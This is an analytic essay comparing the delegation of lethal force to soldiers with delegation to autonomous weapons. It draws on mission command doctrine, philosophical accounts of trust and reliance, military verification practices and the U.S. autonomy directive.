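# Trust and Verification in Military Command: Is Delegating to Machines Different from Delegating to People?

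## Delegation in military command and the question in dispute

Delegation in military command means giving a subordinate the authority to carry out a task while the commander stays answerable for the result. Armies depend on it because nobody can personally direct every patrol, gun crew and aircraft in a large force. The task often includes deciding whom to shoot at. Armed forces now also have weapons that can pick out and attack targets without a person choosing each one, and people disagree about whether sending out such a weapon is the same sort of act as sending out a platoon. One side holds that commanders let people use force because they trust them, and that nobody can trust a machine in that sense. The other holds that commanders have always set limits and checked that subordinates keep them, and that they can do the same with machines.

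### Command, authority and responsibility

*ADP 6-0* (2019), the U.S. Army's manual on command and control, defines command as the lawful authority over subordinates that comes with a rank or an appointment. This authority includes the power to assign tasks, and unlike a manager's orders, a commander's orders are backed by law. Commanders can delegate parts of their authority. A colonel may let a captain decide when to attack, or let a staff officer settle supply questions on the colonel's behalf. The colonel decides how much to delegate based on the person's abilities and experience, and keeps some decisions for herself.

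A commander who delegates authority is still responsible for everything her subordinates do, and they answer to her for how they use that authority. The Army states this rule without much argument, but the reasons are easy to reconstruct. The commander picked the person, set the task, supplied the troops and accepted the risk. And if responsibility passed down with each order, a commander could get rid of it simply by giving an order.

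Delegating to a person makes one more person accountable without relieving anyone else of responsibility. A lieutenant who loses control of his soldiers answers to his captain, who is still responsible for the lieutenant. If a machine replaces the lieutenant, only the captain and the people who built, tested and approved the machine can be questioned or punished.

### Mission command

Armies have long argued over how much to delegate. Under mission command, the approach that most favours delegation, the superior states the purpose and the limits and leaves the method to the subordinate. The usual history starts with Gerhard von Scharnhorst and the other reformers who rebuilt the Prussian army after Napoleon defeated it at Jena in 1806. It continues through Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, to the drill regulations of 1888, which made the approach official. The Germans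 came to call it *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". Vandergriff (2018), in *How the Germans Defined Auftragstaktik*, quotes Moltke's advice of 1869 to order "no more than is absolutely necessary" and let each lower level add the detail. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, draws on recent German scholarship to argue that Scharnhorst's reforms gave later thinkers a starting point, but that the approach itself dates from a cabinet order of December 1858, in which the Prince Regent condemned premature intervention by superiors. Breech-loading rifles then broke up the old columns, and junior officers in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71 had to act without waiting for orders. Opponents feared that the approach would weaken discipline and wanted binding standard procedures, and the argument lasted into the twentieth century.

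Even with this freedom, an officer had to serve his superior's purpose rather than his own aims. The German army also used the method less than its admirers suppose. Stahel reports that the historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels, partly because radio let superiors lead closely. Those divisions were mostly defending, so other units may have differed. A 1944 training paper put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. Higher up, generals went well beyond their orders, which Sigg attributes partly to ambition and rivalry. The latitude a commander gave seems to have depended a good deal on whether he could see and reach his subordinates. Officers sometimes abused that latitude even though they had plenty of values and commitments.

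Today the U.S. Army names seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. A mission order specifies the result to achieve but not the method. Disciplined initiative is the duty to depart from an order that no longer fits the situation, so as to serve the purpose behind it. Under this principle, a subordinate who does nothing because nobody told him to act has failed at his job.

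Mutual trust is essential to all this, and both sides of the dispute can quote the Army's manual on it. The Army defines trust narrowly, as shared confidence that people can be relied on and are competent at their tasks. Nearly as much could be said of a good truck. A little further on, however, the Army bases trust on character and commitment as well as competence, and expects soldiers to see one another's values in action before they extend it, which rules out a truck. For units assembled at short notice, the Army accepts a basic trust resting on common doctrine. It also gives commanders a duty to check on their subordinates, and it lists trust as just one of ten considerations, including training and risk, that bear on how tightly to control a unit.

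Practice has also lagged behind the principles. While the Army was revising the manual, General Townsend of its Training and Doctrine Command admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere" (U.S. Army, *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*). Commanders' statements about trust are therefore weak evidence of how they delegate.

### Intent and rules of engagement: a platoon at a bridge

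Commander's intent is a statement of the purpose and desired outcome of an operation. The Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, so that soldiers two levels below the commander can remember it when the plan fails. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom soldiers may use force.

Suppose a captain gives a platoon, some thirty soldiers under a lieutenant, the task of holding a bridge until nightfall. Her intent, or the reason for the task, is to keep enemy vehicles off the south bank until the battalion has withdrawn. The rules of engagement allow the platoon to fire on enemy troops and vehicles approaching the bridge, but forbid it to fire into the village on the north bank unless someone there is shooting at the platoon.

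In the afternoon enemy trucks start crossing at a ford a kilometre upstream. If the lieutenant stays where he is, he will obey the order but defeat its purpose, so he sends a squad to block the ford and reports the change by radio. Under the captain's intent, he can change his method without new permission, but he would need permission to shell the village, however useful that might be, because the rules of engagement still apply.

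Then a bus full of people stalls on the bridge with enemy soldiers walking behind it. The rules permit fire on the soldiers but don't mention the bus. The law of war still protects the passengers, but somebody has to weigh, within seconds, the danger to them against the danger of letting the soldiers across. The captain is two kilometres away, so she has to rely on the lieutenant's judgment. She has some grounds for doing so because she has trained with him for a year.

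### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *Maintaining Command and Control (C2) of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Cherry and Johnson, 2020) lists some of the competing definitions. In 2018, Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, which would resemble the lieutenant at the ford. The same year, China proposed a list of features that included being impossible to stop once started, which rules out almost every weapon an army would want to buy.

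The American definition is broader and more widely cited. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), applies the term to any weapon system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to issue an update to the directive within 90 days.

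The definition depends on who selects the target. The Department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks, such as four on a road, is a specific group, so an operator who sends a weapon against it has selected the targets. If she sends the weapon against any tank of a given model, she has left the selection to the machine, because a model is not a specific group.

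If a gun on a mast, fitted with cameras and software that recognises vehicles, replaced the platoon at the bridge, the captain could use it in three ways.

- A person approves each attack. The gun detects and tracks vehicles, then waits until an operator picks one. Cherry and Johnson use the common phrase "human in the loop" for this, and the Department would class the gun as semi-autonomous.
- A person supervises and can stop it. The gun selects vehicles and fires on its own while an operator watches, ready to break off the attack. This is "human on the loop", and in the directive an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. The operator must be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, so the arrangement is only as good as her chance of noticing a mistake in time.
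- No person intervenes after launch. The captain switches the gun on, sets its area and hours, and leaves. The human is "out of the loop".

A fire-and-forget missile also operates without human intervention after launch, but the Department counts it as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target beforehand and the launch procedures make it likely that the missile will find only that target. The dispute about delegation is therefore mainly about weapons that select their own targets, whether or not a person monitors them.

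### The two arguments

The argument for a difference in kind goes like this:

- D1. Delegating force to a subordinate rests on trust.
- D2. Trust needs an agent with values and commitments.
- D3. Machines have neither.
- D4. So delegating force to a machine differs in kind from delegating it to a person.

If the difference is one of kind, better performance could not remove it. On this view, a gun that never hit the wrong vehicle in testing would still not be a trusted subordinate. D4 does not by itself rule out using the gun, since a commander might have good reasons to use something she cannot trust.

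D1 has support from serving officers. In *Mission Command*, Daniels (2025), an Air Force captain writing for special operations forces, wants commanders to extend trust by default instead of as a reward for flawless performance. He says a superior has to trust that the subordinate is acting in good faith, within both the confines and the spirit of the order. The spirit of an order is hard to write down as a list of limits, so the bus is an awkward case for anyone who thinks the limits are enough. However, Daniels is writing about people, and he too wants superiors to ask whether they explained the "left and right limits" before they blame a subordinate.

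For the conclusion to follow, D1 must also mean that trust provides something that no amount of checking could. If trust merely saves time, by letting a captain check on her lieutenant less often, then a machine that she cannot trust but can check thoroughly might serve just as well.

The rival argument is shorter:

- L1. Commanders delegate force by setting limits and verifying that subordinates keep to them.
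- L2. Commanders can set limits for machines and verify those too.
- L3. So the two kinds of delegation differ only in degree.

Cherry and Johnson, both military lawyers, compare delegating to machines with delegating to Marines. A Marine commander gives her platoon a mission and its goals, and the Marines choose how to carry it out within the law, the rules of engagement and their standing orders. A self-driving car also has some freedom within programmed bounds, such as geographic restrictions and mechanisms that hand control back to a person. Cherry and Johnson conclude that autonomous weapons have the same kind of bounded freedom. The comparison is partly fair, but a programmer can write down a geographic boundary exactly and can't do that for most of the Marines' duty to spare civilians.

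Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, take the likeness further by suggesting that a soldier could one day express commander's intent to an autonomous swarm, stating the objective, the purpose and any limitations, as long as the soldier and the algorithm had a common set of reference points. A machine might then cope with the ford as well as the bridge. This depends largely on the common reference points, which soldiers get from years of shared training and exercises. Jensen and Kwon propose that the Army start recording such material as data. They present talking to the swarm as where current trends lead and do not claim that anyone can do it yet.

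L1 has the same problem as D1. Nobody doubts that commanders set limits and carry out checks, but the conclusion follows only if these are all that makes the delegation acceptable and the lieutenant's character plays no important part. So the two sides can agree about nearly everything that happens at the bridge before the bus arrives, but they disagree about what the captain is relying on once her instructions no longer cover the situation.

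These premises call for different kinds of evidence. "What trust, reliance and verification mean" first examines D2, which is a claim about what trust is. "How commanders combine trust with checking" tests D1 and L1 against what commanders do, and "What the law asks of a commander who delegates" tests L1 against their legal duties. "Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on" examines D3 and whether D2's standard for trust is too strict. "The argument that both are delegation within set limits" tests whether L3 follows from L1 and L2. L2 is largely an engineering claim, so "What testing and supervision can show about an autonomous weapon" examines it, and "What governments and armed forces now require" tests it again against the rules in force. D4 and L3 cannot both be true, and the conclusion decides between them.

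## What trust, reliance and verification mean

According to D2, trust requires an agent with values and commitments. Whether that is true depends on what trust is, which philosophers have debated since the 1980s without settling. Most agree that trusting someone involves more than relying on them, but they disagree about what else it involves. Whether anyone could trust a machine depends largely on the answer.

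### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever the reason for the behaviour. A person can do this despite having doubts, since relying on an event only requires planning on the supposition that it will happen, according to Richard Holton, whose view is covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. When the captain tells her battalion that the bridge will stay closed until nightfall, she is relying on her lieutenant, his radio and the weather.

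Many later accounts of trust start from Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which argues that trusting someone means depending on that person's good will toward oneself, and that this is why trust can be betrayed. Baier contrasts this with the case of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them, because they depended only on his habits. As a first approximation, Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will.

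Kant's neighbours relied on him much as they would have relied on a clock, so the distinction between trust and reliance is not simply one between people and machines. Baier also describes customers who may go on buying food from shops after somebody has poisoned some of it. They no longer trust their fellow shoppers, but they expect the new security guards to frighten poisoners off. A captain can rely on a lieutenant's fear of a court martial in the same way. D1 therefore can't be true of every order an officer gives. Its defenders need a narrower claim, perhaps that delegating force *well* rests on trust.

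On Baier's analysis, trust also involves discretion, because one person lets another look after something she cares about and leaves him some choice in how to do it. A reader of the paper objected that a child sent to post a letter has no choices to make. Baier answered that mailboxes are sometimes sealed, as in Washington on Inauguration Day, and that a parent then trusts the child to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. Like the child, the lieutenant who saw trucks crossing at the ford had to use his discretion.

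On Baier's account, trusting someone also involves setting limits, which L1 puts at the centre of delegation. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however kindly he meant it. Someone with discretion inside the limits can still abuse it and pass the result off as an honest mistake. Baier considers this exposure to disguised ill will the special risk of trust.

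### What the trusted party must have

The most minimal accounts define trust without reference to motive. The sociologist Diego Gambetta treats trust as a subjective probability, so the more likely I think you are to do what I am counting on, the more I trust you. Your motives matter only as evidence of how likely you are to do it. Critics object that, on this account, Kant's neighbours trusted him when they relied on his regular walks to tell the time. *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, a philosophical paper on what makes people worthy of trust, also argues that a category covering every kind of dependence is too mixed to explain what social scientists want it to explain, such as why people cooperate.

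Russell Hardin, a political scientist, thinks self-interest can make someone trustworthy. On his account, you are trustworthy to me when you want our relationship to continue and therefore treat my interests as part of your own. A lieutenant who needs a good report from his captain fits this well. The Stanford entry's counterexample is an employer who treats the women on his staff decently only because he wants to keep them around to daydream about. On Hardin's account they can trust him, though they would hardly say they did if they knew his motive. The ambitious lieutenant's motive has a similar weakness, since it gives him reason to serve the captain's interests only to the extent that she is likely to find out what he did.

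Holton thinks trust differs from reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. Someone who trusts other people treats them as responsible for their actions and is ready to feel betrayed if they fail him. Katherine Hawley, another philosopher, replies that we treat people as responsible in many dealings where trust doesn't come up. If her partner comes to rely on her to cook every night, and knows she has never agreed to it, he shouldn't feel betrayed when she stops.

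In 1996 Karen Jones held a view of trust close to Baier's. She described it as optimism about another's good will and competence, together with the expectation that the other will be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. She later dropped the requirement of good will because it left out too many cases if it meant friendly feeling, and became a "meaningless catchall" if read more broadly. She kept the expectation that the other will respond to being counted on. *From Trust to Trustworthiness* defends a view of this kind, on which a trustworthy person is competent and responds directly to the fact that someone is counting on her. An engineer can hold back a river with an embankment, but the river cannot take into account that a village depends on it. The paper argues that we need a separate word for trust because people can take such dependence into account.

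Hawley proposes that trusting someone to do something means believing that he has a commitment to do it and relying on him to keep that commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* repeats her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch. If I depend on his leftovers for my lunch, I am only relying on him. But if we have planned to eat together and he brings nothing, he owes me an apology. On Hawley's account, the trusted person's motive doesn't matter, and the commitment can come with a job.

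Andrew Kirton objects to this with the example of a navy veteran who recalled struggling in the water after his ship sank, while the officers sat fairly safely in lifeboats. The rescuers had a duty to save officers first, but he and the other enlisted men trusted them to ignore it. The rescuers did their duty, and he felt betrayed. If the men did trust the rescuers, they trusted them to break a commitment.

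Good will seems a poor explanation of trust in armies. Baier says that we trust our enemies not to shoot when we put out a white flag, but she has to allow that the good will involved may be minimal. It is more natural to say that the enemy has a commitment, under law and custom, to respect the flag. An officer can likewise trust a lieutenant who arrived yesterday and can't stand her, because he holds a commission and she expects him to honour it. Hawley's account explains both cases. Kirton's sailor remains a problem for it, and the problem matters for command because disciplined initiative also requires subordinates to know when to depart from what they were told.

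In management research, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They name ability, benevolence and integrity as the three things that make someone seem trustworthy. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that some researchers separate ability from the other two because beliefs about ability are more rational and objective. In the security settings it discusses, the more subjective beliefs about benevolence and especially integrity influence people's behaviour more than beliefs about ability do.

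Defence writers also use the definition of trust given by Rousseau and colleagues (1998). *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British training card for people who develop military AI, quotes it as the intention to accept vulnerability because of positive expectations about the "intentions or behaviour of another". Because of the "or", positive expectations about behaviour are enough, and a commander can have those about almost anything.

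### Whether a machine qualifies

Suppose the captain has replaced the platoon with the gun on a mast. Whether she can say she trusts the gun, or only that she relies on it, depends on which account of trust she uses.

| Account | What the trusted party must have | The gun |
|---|---|---|
| Gambetta | A high enough probability of doing the task | Qualifies if it works well |
| Rousseau and colleagues | Intentions or behaviour of which one can expect good | Qualifies on behaviour |
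| Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | Ability, benevolence, integrity | Has ability only |
| Hardin | An interest in keeping up the relationship | Has none, though its maker may |
| Baier | Good will | Has none |
| Holton | Responsibility for its actions | Has none, so feeling betrayed would be misplaced |
| Jones | Competence and a response to being counted on | Has competence only |
| Hawley | A commitment | Has none, though the officer who approved it may |

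Jones drew this conclusion herself in 1996, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." By artificial agents she meant bodies such as firms and governments. The gun fails her test because it has no will of its own, though a machine that had one might pass.

D2 is therefore true on most philosophers' accounts of trust and false on Gambetta's, and no trial of the gun could show which account is right. This makes D2 a weaker premise than it looks, because the captain could adopt Gambetta's definition and say she trusts the gun without anything changing at the bridge. People who think the difference between trust and reliance matters need to show that a commander loses something when she relies on something without trusting it.

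*From Trust to Trustworthiness* suggests a practical difference. The lieutenant knows what the captain is counting on him for, and he can treat that as a reason to act when his instructions don't cover a situation, as happened when the bus stalled. A gun's perfect record against trucks gives the captain no such assurance about the bus. This difference would remain even if everybody agreed to use the word "trust" for both.

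Some philosophers instead distinguish two kinds of trust. Paul Faulkner separates predictive trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will go well, from affective trust, where one also expects the other person to come through *because* one is depending on him. Only affective trust can be betrayed. Heather Roff and David Danks draw a similar distinction for autonomous weapons, between trust in a system's predictability and trust in its values and dispositions.

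Defence writers often use "trust" in the predictive sense. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, acknowledge that traditional definitions include good will and that some people reject talk of trusting AI for that reason. They then adopt a definition on which positive expectations of a system's behaviour may be enough, whatever its intentions. This definition amounts to reliance and is reasonable for a paper about using AI in headquarters, but a general who says in this sense that she trusts a weapon has not contradicted Baier.

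### Four acts of verification

Verification, in the broad sense that matters to commanders, means gathering evidence that an agent or system meets the requirements set for it. It covers four different acts. Three examples help distinguish them: a sentry guarding an ammunition store from midnight to four, a lieutenant who joined the company last week, and a sergeant who has served in it for fifteen years.

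*Selection and testing* come before the task. The army has trained the lieutenant as an officer, and the captain may take him on an exercise before she assigns him a bridge. She learns how he behaves in situations like the ones she tried, but has to guess how he will behave in others. She has already done most of this work with the sergeant.

*Bounding* fixes the area, time, targets and conditions for action. The sentry may not leave the store, and his orders specify whom he may challenge and when he may fire. Bounding produces no evidence by itself, but it belongs with verification because it gives the other checks a standard to measure against and limits the damage if they miss something. Some bounds are harder to break than others. A lieutenant ordered not to fire into the village can still do so, but a gun with a steel stop welded to its mounting cannot turn far enough to hit it.

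*Monitoring* happens during the task. It helps only if the watcher understands what she sees and can act in time. The captain is two kilometres from the bridge, so she monitors mostly by listening to the lieutenant on the radio. If he lies, or leaves out the part he is ashamed of, she learns little about what is happening. For Baier, trusting people with discretion includes trusting them not to mislead us about how they have used it. Much of the checking that armies do on people therefore depends on those people's honesty.

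*Review* happens after the task, through reports, inspections and inquiries. It comes too late to change how that task was done, but it can change who gets the next one. Expecting a review also makes people do the task better. A sentry stays awake partly because he knows that someone will read the log in the morning. The prospect of an inquiry doesn't change how an automated gun behaves, although it might make the engineers who build the gun more careful.

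### Verification and validation in engineering

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly, to mean checking whether a system meets its specification. Validation means checking whether a system that meets its specification also does the job people need done. Suppose the specification requires the gun to recognise enemy trucks at 800 metres in daylight. The gun passes verification if it recognises the trucks that testers drive past it. But if the specification doesn't mention buses, the gun can pass and still be unfit for use at the bridge. Only validation could reveal this problem, and the testers would have to think of trying a bus.

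A captain has no specification to check her lieutenant against. She wants to know whether he can hold a bridge, so nearly all her checks on him are closer to validation than to verification. An engineer who tells her that a weapon has been verified may mean only that it meets its specification, which is much less than she would mean by "verified".

Tate's *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021) treats verification against design specifications as one of several sources of evidence, along with reliability testing and studies of how people handle the system. Tate, writing for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American non-profit that does research for the government, calls a system trustworthy if it dependably does well what its designers intended, dependably avoids doing undesirable things, and will dependably be used correctly by the people who work with it.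 This definition describes reliability, extended to cover the operator, and does not include good will or commitment.

He also distinguishes between trustworthy, trusted and assured systems. A system is assured when its regulators have enough justified confidence to approve it for particular uses. An assurance case is the argument and evidence they rely on. Public trust can have other sources. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it told the public that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This may well have reassured nervous passengers, though it was of no use to regulators.

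Tate wants people to stop talking about "building in" trust and instead say who needs confidence in which claim, and on what evidence. That seems right for machines. The captain needs to know whether the gun will stay within its arc, and calling her confidence "trust" adds nothing to the evidence.

### Whether checking excludes trust

One simple argument is that nobody can trust and verify at once. If trust is accepted vulnerability, a person who checks is refusing some of it, and one who checked everything would have none left to accept. Baier came close to this argument in 1992, in a passage quoted in ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust*. She wrote that only those with limited knowledge, and usually even less control, can trust anyone, so an omniscient and otherwise omnipotent God could not.

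Ordinary cases also suggest that checking on people is incompatible with trusting them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home after work and then secretly follows him the whole way. Even if she says she still trusts him, she seems to have stopped. Baier called trust a "fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even when they are healthy. If the argument works, it counts against D1, because armies check on everyone.

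Total knowledge and control would leave no room for trust, but it doesn't follow that every check removes it. An officer who walks round the posts twice a night watches each sentry for only a few minutes out of four hours. For the rest of that time, the sleeping company depends on the sentry to stay awake. The officer also checks every post, whoever is on duty, so the sentry has no reason to take the check as a judgement of his character. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that monitoring may begin to reduce trust only past a certain threshold, though nobody has said exactly where that threshold lies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager.

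Baier thought that trust is compatible with some checking. According to *Baier's Hume*, her list of the ways trust can go wrong includes constant vigilance and testing, as well as never checking for fear of insulting someone.

A check may also test something other than loyalty. The captain asks the new lieutenant to explain his plan back to her, and discovers that he thinks "south bank" means the near side of the bridge. She learns that one of them was unclear, but nothing about his good will. For Baier, trust also means depending on people's competence, so a captain who goes over the lieutenant's map reading does not trust him with maps. But trust is always trust with something in particular, so she can still trust him to tell her when he is lost. She has to, because otherwise most of her monitoring is worthless.

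Checking can build trust, as it did with the sergeant. The captain and her predecessors have inspected his work and read his reports for years, and now she seldom checks. Baier thought that reasonable trust needs good grounds, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will, and this record gives the captain good grounds. Faulkner sees a tension here, because a person who believes in someone only when she has the evidence does not seem to trust him. But the captain's evidence comes from past tasks, and she isn't asking for more evidence about tonight's task. The sergeant could still betray her, and his long record would make the betrayal worse.

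Checking people too closely can weaken their motivation to be trustworthy. The economist Vittorio Pelligra proposes that being trusted can itself motivate people to behave in a trustworthy way, an effect he calls "trust responsiveness". Parents rely on this effect when they lend the car to an unreliable teenager in the hope of making him more responsible, and so does a captain who gives a shaky lieutenant a real task. If the captain then stands behind him all afternoon, she may lose the effect. A gun has no motivation that daily testing could weaken, so this reason for limiting checks applies only to people.

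Trust and checking therefore exclude each other only when they concern the same matter at the same time, and even then only past some threshold. An army that inspects everything may still depend on trust, and constant talk about trust doesn't rule out depending mostly on inspections. To tell which an army depends on, it is more useful to look past the number of checks to how much discretion a commander leaves a subordinate once they are in place, and to what she knows about him when she decides to leave him more.

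## How commanders combine trust with checking

Commanders both trust their subordinates and check on them, and the balance changes during an operation. They do most of their checking before the fighting starts and some after it ends. During the fighting, they depend largely on people they cannot see. D1 and L1 therefore each describe part of what commanders do.

Commanders have long combined trust with checking. In January 1778 the American commissioners in Paris sent Captain John Paul Jones to sea in the *Ranger*, an episode that B. A. Friedman and Olivia Garard, both Marine officers, retell in War on the Rocks' *Technology-Enabled Mission Command*. The commissioners told Jones that they relied on his ability and zeal, and so left him to harass the enemies of the United States in whatever way he judged best, within the laws of war and the terms of his commission. They couldn't find out whether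 he was keeping to those limits until news of him reached a port, whereas an infantry captain today can check far more.

### One order through an infantry company

Suppose the captain learns a day in advance that her company must hold the river. She works through the eight steps of the Army's troop leading procedures. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) describes them for platoon leaders, and company commanders use them too. The Army has since issued a version dated June 2025, according to Battle Order's *ATP 3-21.8 Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad*, a page in an online archive of manuals.

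While she plans, the captain has to judge her own people. The Army tells leaders to ask what strengths and weaknesses their subordinate leaders have, and to assess their own force "realistically and unemotionally". She gives the bridge to the lieutenant she has trained with for a year, and a quieter stretch of bank to the one who arrived last week, based on what she learned from checking their work on earlier tasks.

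She then issues the operation order, which covers the situation, the mission, how the company will carry it out, supply, and command arrangements. The Army wants her to do this in person, if possible on the ground or over a model of it, and to look her lieutenants in the eye to make sure they understand. Before they leave, each gives a confirmation brief. At a minimum, he tells her the unit's mission and intent, the intent of the commander above her, his own tasks and their purpose, and when he will brief his own soldiers. The brief tests whether he understood the order, but she learns very little from it about whether he will carry it out.

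A few hours later the lieutenant has a plan and explains it to the captain in a backbrief. She may find that he has placed a machine gun where it can only fire towards the village, and she can have him move it before anyone is in danger. *Backbriefs*, an older piece of Army guidance, recommends using them often. It also says that they reveal fewer problems than hands-on rehearsals, and that they are the only rehearsal many units do.

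In a rehearsal, soldiers practise what they expect to do. The most thorough kind is done at combat speed with all their equipment, and at night if the operation will be at night. The U.S. Army advises leaders to let subordinates move the rehearsal forward instead of dictating each step, because this shows whether the subordinates understand the plan. The captain can ask what the platoon will do if trucks appear upstream and watch how it responds, but she won't learn how it would handle the bus unless somebody thinks to include one in the rehearsal.

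Rehearsals and briefings also prepare subordinates to work without their commander. The U.S. Army's *Delegating to Discomfort* describes infantry companies in which junior leaders brief parts of the order, while the commander, her deputy and the senior sergeant remain responsible for its quality. The juniors may have to carry out the plan without those three, and the company is more likely to survive losing its leaders if the juniors have practiced. The same briefing lets the captain check her subordinates and train them to need less checking.

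Inspection comes next, and here the Army hardly relies on trust. It calls supervision the primary responsibility of all leaders and expects officers and sergeants to check everything important to the mission. Team leaders spot-check their soldiers throughout the preparation, squad leaders make a final inspection, and the platoon leader and platoon sergeant make another. Even a sergeant with fifteen years in the company goes through these checks. Leaders may not delegate them below team leader. They look at ammunition, radios, spare batteries and night-vision devices, and they question soldiers on the mission and the rules of engagement.

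The captain has also drawn control measures on the map, such as phase lines along a stream or a road, checkpoints on hilltops, and a limit of advance. These set bounds and make monitoring easier, since the lieutenant can report his position with one code word when he crosses a line. She may add a weapons control status, a graded order on how freely troops may fire. Some control measures mark where authority passes from one commander to another. On a road march, units come under a march commander at the start point and return to their own commanders at the release point.

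Once the platoon is in position, the captain checks less. The lieutenant reports by radio, and she can walk over to the bridge, but then she isn't with her other platoons. She can't know from the earlier steps what he will do about the bus, but she does know that he understood the purpose, had a sensible plan, had working radios and enough ammunition, and did reasonable things when surprised in rehearsal.

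Afterwards the platoon accounts for its weapons, goes through a debrief and writes a report. In an after-action review the soldiers discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what to change. The review works only if they are candid about their mistakes. Footage could help where memory or candour fails. In an Army magazine distributed by DVIDS (2025), the U.S. military's media service, two officers, Borawski and McCurry, write about using small drones to improve these reviews.

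Some of these steps would be easier with the gun on a mast than with a platoon, because a technician can inspect the gun completely and load the map boundaries into its software. But the gun can't give a backbrief, so the captain would lose her chance to find out beforehand how her subordinate has understood the job.

### Looking past the reporting chain

Reports lose detail as they move up the chain of command. A lieutenant might send a captain six sentences about a river ford, the captain sends the battalion one, and the division may see only a coloured square on a chart. Each person who passes the report on also has reasons to make things sound a little better than they are.

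The historian Martin van Creveld argues in *Command in War* (1985) that commanders need a "directed telescope", a way to look past the reporting chain at whatever they choose. Napoleon used a group of trusted officers, whom he sent to inspect a road, a fortress or one of his own corps and who reported directly to him. Van Creveld sees the telescope as a supplement to ordinary reports. A commander should use the reports to decide which questions to ask and the telescope to answer them. On a smaller scale, the Army tells small-unit leaders to go and verify in person, if time allows, what higher headquarters has told them about the enemy.

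The telescope was a check that itself depended on trust, because Napoleon had to believe the officers he sent. He had few such officers and they travelled by horse, so he could look closely at only a few things at a time and otherwise left his marshals to act on their own.

Helicopters and radios loosened this limit. Van Creveld describes American company commanders in Vietnam who fought on the ground while the battalion commander circled overhead, with the brigade commander above him and the division commander higher still. Today commanders can watch by video feed without flying. Friedman and Garard fear that new networks will let commanders bypass the chain of command altogether and will feed an "insatiable need for certainty and immediacy". Daniels attributes much of superiors' interference to curiosity and hubris, and thinks modern connections give them an "illusion of perfect oversight".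 At the bridge, a colonel with a drone feed could see the bus but might not know what the villagers had told the lieutenant a minute earlier.

Some commanders deliberately limit their own oversight. Friedman and Garard report that James Mattis, the Marine general who later became Secretary of Defense, used a "skip-echelon" technique. He left some levels of command without the lawyers and other specialists that other commanders put at every level, and accepted the judgement of the staffs below. They think a commander should understand the intent of superiors two levels up but not get too involved more than one level down. Daniels makes an exception when a superior receives vital new intelligence. The superior must pass it on and may order a change if the intelligence is serious enough.

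Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, object to the assumption that the person on the spot should normally decide. They distinguish situational awareness (knowing what is happening) from situational understanding (knowing why it is happening and what to do about it). Technology has made awareness easy to get, but understanding remains rare because most officers are neither brilliant nor foolish, and the person who has it may be a staff officer far from the battle. They argue that decisions should move to higher levels of command when strategic risk is high, the problem is complex or there are few operations, and to lower levels when speed matters, communications are poor or there is a lot of local detail to consider. They also expect the automation of fighting units to shift control to higher levels, since a junior leader could hardly process information fast enough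 to correct the machines.

This seems right but incomplete, because somebody has to judge who understands the situation best, and a general watching a screen is likely to think he does. None of these writers measures how often superiors interfere or how much harm it does. They argue from history and professional experience, and they mostly disagree about how often superiors can see the situation well enough to intervene.

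### When checks produce false reports

Wong and Gerras, retired officers who teach at the U.S. Army War College, describe in *Lying to Ourselves* (2015) how formal verification can go wrong. They start with how much the Army requires its units to do and certify. A 2002 War College study found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's Inspector General visited 16 locations and found none where companies could complete all the training and administrative tasks required before deployment.

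A commander who is 41 days short can either report that she failed or report something untrue. Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of officers to find out which option they chose. The officers included captains at two Army posts, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Most discussions began with denials, but after about twenty minutes the officers would start to speak of "fudging" or "checking the box" and then give examples.

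One captain said a nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once in each man's name. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, although he knew they would break down if he had to move them. One unit gathered its soldiers around a radio, told them "Don't touch girls", and reported its quarterly sexual assault training as done. Officers also routinely invented dates for counselling sessions that never took place, and the superiors who signed the forms knew it.

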